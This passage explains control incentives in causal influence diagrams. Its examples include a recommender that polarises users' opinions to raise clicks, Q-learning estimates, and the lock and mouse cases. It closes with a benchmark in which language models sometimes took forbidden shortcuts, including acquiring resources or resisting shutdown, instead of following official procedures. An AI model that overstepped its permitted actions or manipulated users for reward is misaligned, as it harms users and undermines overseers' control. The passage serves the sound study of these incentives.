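| Political posts, opinions as after apolitical | 6 | 10 |
| Incentive on opinion? | Yes | No |

These models match the two diagrams that Everitt and colleagues compare in their appendix. Both diagrams give the same outcomes under every policy. Recording users' opinions wouldn't reveal which model is right, because users always have the opinions their posts produce. Someone would have to change the opinions without changing the posts.

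Under a standard from the 1990s, an influence diagram is causal if every variable that responds to the decision is downstream of it. Both diagrams meet this standard, since opinions and clicks are downstream of the posts in each. Everitt and colleagues' stricter standard excludes the wrong diagram, but they acknowledge that applying it requires knowing the causal relationships in advance. They add that many of these relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. The recommender's designers chose its objective, but not what makes people click.

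### A learner and its estimates

Even when every arrow is correct, the answer can depend on which part of a system counts as the agent. The 2024 thesis that extends the paper illustrates this with a Q-learning example it credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a program learns from experience to estimate the reward that follows each action, then chooses the action with the highest estimate.

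In the example, an action affects the next state of the environment, which affects the reward. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on a path from decision to utility, so the diagram permits a control incentive on it. But we could instead model the agent as only the part of the program that compares the estimates, with the estimate for the chosen action as its utility. Training fixes this estimate before the program acts, so the next state can't affect it and there is no control incentive on that state.

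Table A gives both answers. A well-trained program would estimate 8.8 clicks for political posts and 5.4 for apolitical ones.

| Utility in the model | Political posts | Political posts, opinions as after apolitical | Incentive on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 8.8 | 5.2 | Yes |
| The program's estimate of clicks | 8.8 | 8.8 | No |

Both rows describe the same program, which shows political posts and polarises 80% of its users. Under the second model, the polarisation is a side effect, but the thesis points out that a side effect may still be finely tuned to the reward. The tuning took place during training. If political posts had polarised only 20% of users then, the estimates would have been 5.2 and 5.4, and the program would show apolitical posts.

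In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed a remedy with a similar weakness: rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of users' original preferences. In their diagram, no path leads from the opinions that posts produce to the predicted clicks, so the recommender has no incentive to control those opinions. *Discovering Agents* objects that the diagram doesn't show where the predictions come from. If designers fit the model to past clicks, as they commonly do, the predictions reflect the posts' effect on people's opinions. In table A, the predictions would be 8.8 and 5.4, and the recommender would keep polarising users.

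Everitt and colleagues had warned against this in their text and suggested predicting how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. If users start with the opinions they would have after seeing apolitical posts, the correct predictions would be 5.2 and 5.4, and the recommender would choose apolitical posts. The same diagram fits both ways of making the predictions.

### Finding the agent by experiment

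*Discovering Agents* tries to replace the modeller's judgement with experiments. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. To make this testable, it pairs each ordinary variable with a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how the first depends on its causes. Researchers change one mechanism at a time, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its policy changes too.

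One example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The mouse would learn to choose left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice made it slip three quarters of the time. But if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adapting its choice to changes in the ice. These responses show that getting the cheese is the mouse's utility and that its position is a means to it.

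In the predicted-clicks example, changing how posts affect opinions changes the trained predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. *Discovering Agents* takes this as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. It concludes that a diagram can be relied on to analyse incentives only if every non-decision variable's mechanism is independent of other mechanisms. Predicted clicks violate this condition because their mechanism depends on the mechanism for opinions.

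The paper also uses three diagrams to analyse a two-part version of Christiano's example. A critic, whose objective is accuracy, estimates the reward for each action, and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate.

| Diagram | Incentive on the next state? |
|---|---|
| The critic is the only agent | No |
| The critic and the actor are separate agents | The single-agent definition does not apply |
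| One agent chooses actions to get reward, and the estimates are left out | Yes |

They reject the critic-only diagram as a modelling mistake, because the system as a whole is plainly trying to influence the state. Their experiments lead to the two-agent diagram, and they accept the simpler diagram with one reward-seeking agent as accurate but less detailed. A definition for several agents would have to capture what the critic and the actor achieve jointly. The thesis notes that if one includes the Q-learner's estimate as another agent's decision, with accuracy as its goal, the same variables meet the graph condition as before, so adding a second agent is not enough by itself.

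The experiments have to include the process that created the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because their policies stop changing once training ends. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. On this view, the training process adapts to the effect of political posts on opinions, and the finished Q-learner follows the resulting policy.

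The labels the method assigns also depend on the list of variables it starts from. If the list omits the true utility, the method labels the utility's direct causes as utilities instead. A researcher who left clicks out of the recommender's model could conclude that the recommender values polarisation for its own sake. According to the thesis, the results also depend on which quantities the modeller treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables, and understanding this dependence will take further research.

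### Goals and the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. They mainly criticise a measure based on causal influence diagrams, which scores how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility. In their view, the score describes how well the modelling framework fits the system.

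One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. They also object that these diagrams contain a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it. If two mice watch each other while deciding where to go, each one's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

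Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' weights to a classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They conclude that different weights can implement the same goal, but concede that the classifier's own limitations could explain the result. The experiment is weak evidence about large models, where researchers usually examine a network's activity rather than its raw weights.

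Part of this criticism does not apply to control incentives, because their definition starts from a utility that the modeller supplies. If a company trains a recommender on clicks, the training code specifies that utility, though whether the trained system pursues clicks remains open. The modeller's freedom also has limits. The chosen variables and functions determine the answer, and an experiment on opinions could refute a model that wrongly omits the arrow from opinion to clicks. It is harder to imagine an experiment that would show whether a Q-learner maximises its reward or its estimate, since both descriptions are accurate. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

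### The world or the agent's beliefs

The functions in a model can describe either the world, as in the definition of a control incentive, or the agent's beliefs about it. A model of the world predicts behaviour best when the agent has learned its environment well. Suppose a recommender learned table A from one group of users and now serves another group that follows table B, where opinions don't affect clicks. The recommender has a control incentive on opinion in a model of its beliefs, but not in a model of the world. If the operators stopped posts from affecting opinions, and the recommender knew this, it would expect 5.2 clicks from political posts and 5.4 from apolitical ones. It would switch to apolitical posts and lose 2 clicks per user, because political posts get 8 clicks under table B and apolitical ones get 6.

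An agent can also predict the results of all its decisions correctly and still have the wrong causal model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an agent "grounded" if its internal model gives the right distribution of outcomes for every decision in its training environment. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome that also depends on blood pressure. They construct two internal models that make identical predictions for the training environment, then ask what each implies for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at 1.

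| | Average outcome, treatment 0 | Average outcome, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure held at 1, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure held at 1, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system prefers treatment 1 in training whichever model it has, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour there what it would choose for the new patients. The training data show only that the advantage it expects from treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which an observer can rule out some decisions. This condition is easier to meet if the value the intervention sets was already common in training.

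The two models at the start of this section raise the same problem for control incentives. A recommender based on either model would show political posts. Suppose posts then stopped changing users' opinions, and all users remained unpolarised. A recommender that attributes clicks to posts would still expect 10 clicks from political posts and 6 from apolitical ones. One that attributes clicks to opinion would expect 6 from either, so it would no longer have a reason to prefer political posts. We can't tell from a recommender's earlier choices which of the two it is.

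### Several decisions

The definition covers one decision, so if a problem has several, we must fix a policy for the others before we can apply it. The thesis gives the example of a combination lock with two dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. An agent sets one dial and then the other. The lock opens only at 9, 9, and opening it gives a utility of 1.

If the first dial is at 9 when the agent sets the second, the best choice is 9 and any other number would reduce the utility from 1 to 0, so there is a control incentive on the second dial's position. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so there is no incentive. A learner that hasn't yet discovered the first number therefore has no reason to control the second dial, although a fully trained one does.

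The thesis distinguishes four kinds of incentive by how one fills in the other decisions:

- **A-pre-optimal:** The incentive is present under all policies for the other decisions.
- **A-optimal:** It is present whenever the other decisions come from an optimal policy for the whole problem.
- **E-optimal:** It is present for at least one optimal policy.
- **E-pre-optimal:** It is present for at least one policy of any quality.

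Each kind of incentive implies the ones listed after it. The original lock has an A-optimal incentive on the second dial but not an A-pre-optimal one. Some invented variants of the lock distinguish the remaining kinds. In two of these variants, the agent can use a spare key instead of setting the first dial, which makes the second dial irrelevant.

| Lock | A-pre-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal |
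|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second dial matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both dials must be at 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A spare key works equally well | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Using the spare key is worth 2 instead of 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, an optimal agent uses the key, so the second dial matters only to an agent that has already made a mistake. That incentive can therefore matter when studying a system that is still learning, but not when studying a perfectly trained one.

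The graph condition can rule out all four kinds at once. If the diagram fails the condition with the other decisions treated as ordinary variables, no policy for those decisions can create an incentive.

### Incentives and observed behaviour

Because the definition assumes optimal policies, we can't infer from an incentive how often a real system will act on it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often language models take actions such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown when these would help with a task. The models worked on seven routine computer jobs in an isolated test environment. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. Software checked the environment's final state to determine whether a model had finished the job and whether it had taken the shortcut.

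Each job had eight versions, and each of ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per version. The table shows four of the versions. The counts for permitted shortcuts are approximate because they come from the reported differences between versions.

| Version | Shortcut permitted? | Shortcut useful? | Official procedure works? | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
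| Baseline | No | Yes | Yes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Permitted and useful | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted and useless | Yes | No | Yes | About 1 (0.5%) |
| Official procedure blocked | No | Yes | No | 37 (17.6%) |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most relevant to incentives. The models had permission in both versions, so usefulness should have made little difference if they took shortcuts out of habit or because they misunderstood the rules. The gap of 7.6 percentage points suggests that they often took the shortcut because it helped.

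The benchmark comparison tests whether a model adapts to how useful the shortcut is. It does not measure a control incentive, because the test for one keeps the policy fixed. In the benchmark, a model could discover that the shortcut was useless and choose differently, as the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves. The comparison therefore does not isolate the causal path that makes the shortcut useful.

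The rates also differ from those of an optimal agent whose only goal is to finish the job. When the official procedure works, such an agent can finish without the shortcut, so it has no control incentive on anything that only the shortcut affects, but the models took the permitted, useful shortcut in about 8% of runs. When the official procedure is blocked, the same agent would take the shortcut every time, but the models did so in fewer than 18% of runs. The models may have had following the rules as a second goal, or they may have failed to find the shortcut or make it work. The totals fit either explanation.

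Across all versions, the models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. This includes runs where they had permission, so it is not a rate of rule-breaking. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. These two models account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and no other model exceeded 6.5%. Three of the seven jobs produced 73 of the cases. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts rests on only about 18 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain and may not hold for other models or tasks.

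The researchers also used language models to help review the 86 transcripts, and the review supported the software's finding of a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 78 of those, the model's messages connected the shortcut to the job, and in 74 the model had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this is evidence about the models' actions, not their underlying goals. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned that the model might be in a test, but the researchers can't tell how often a model suspected this without saying so.

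In a small follow-up, researchers changed the instructions for the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could complete the job by reporting that they were stuck, the number fell to 4 of 18. An agent whose only goal was to finish would behave this way, since it no longer needed the shortcut. But a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules also reduced the number to 4 of 18, although it gave the models no new way to finish.
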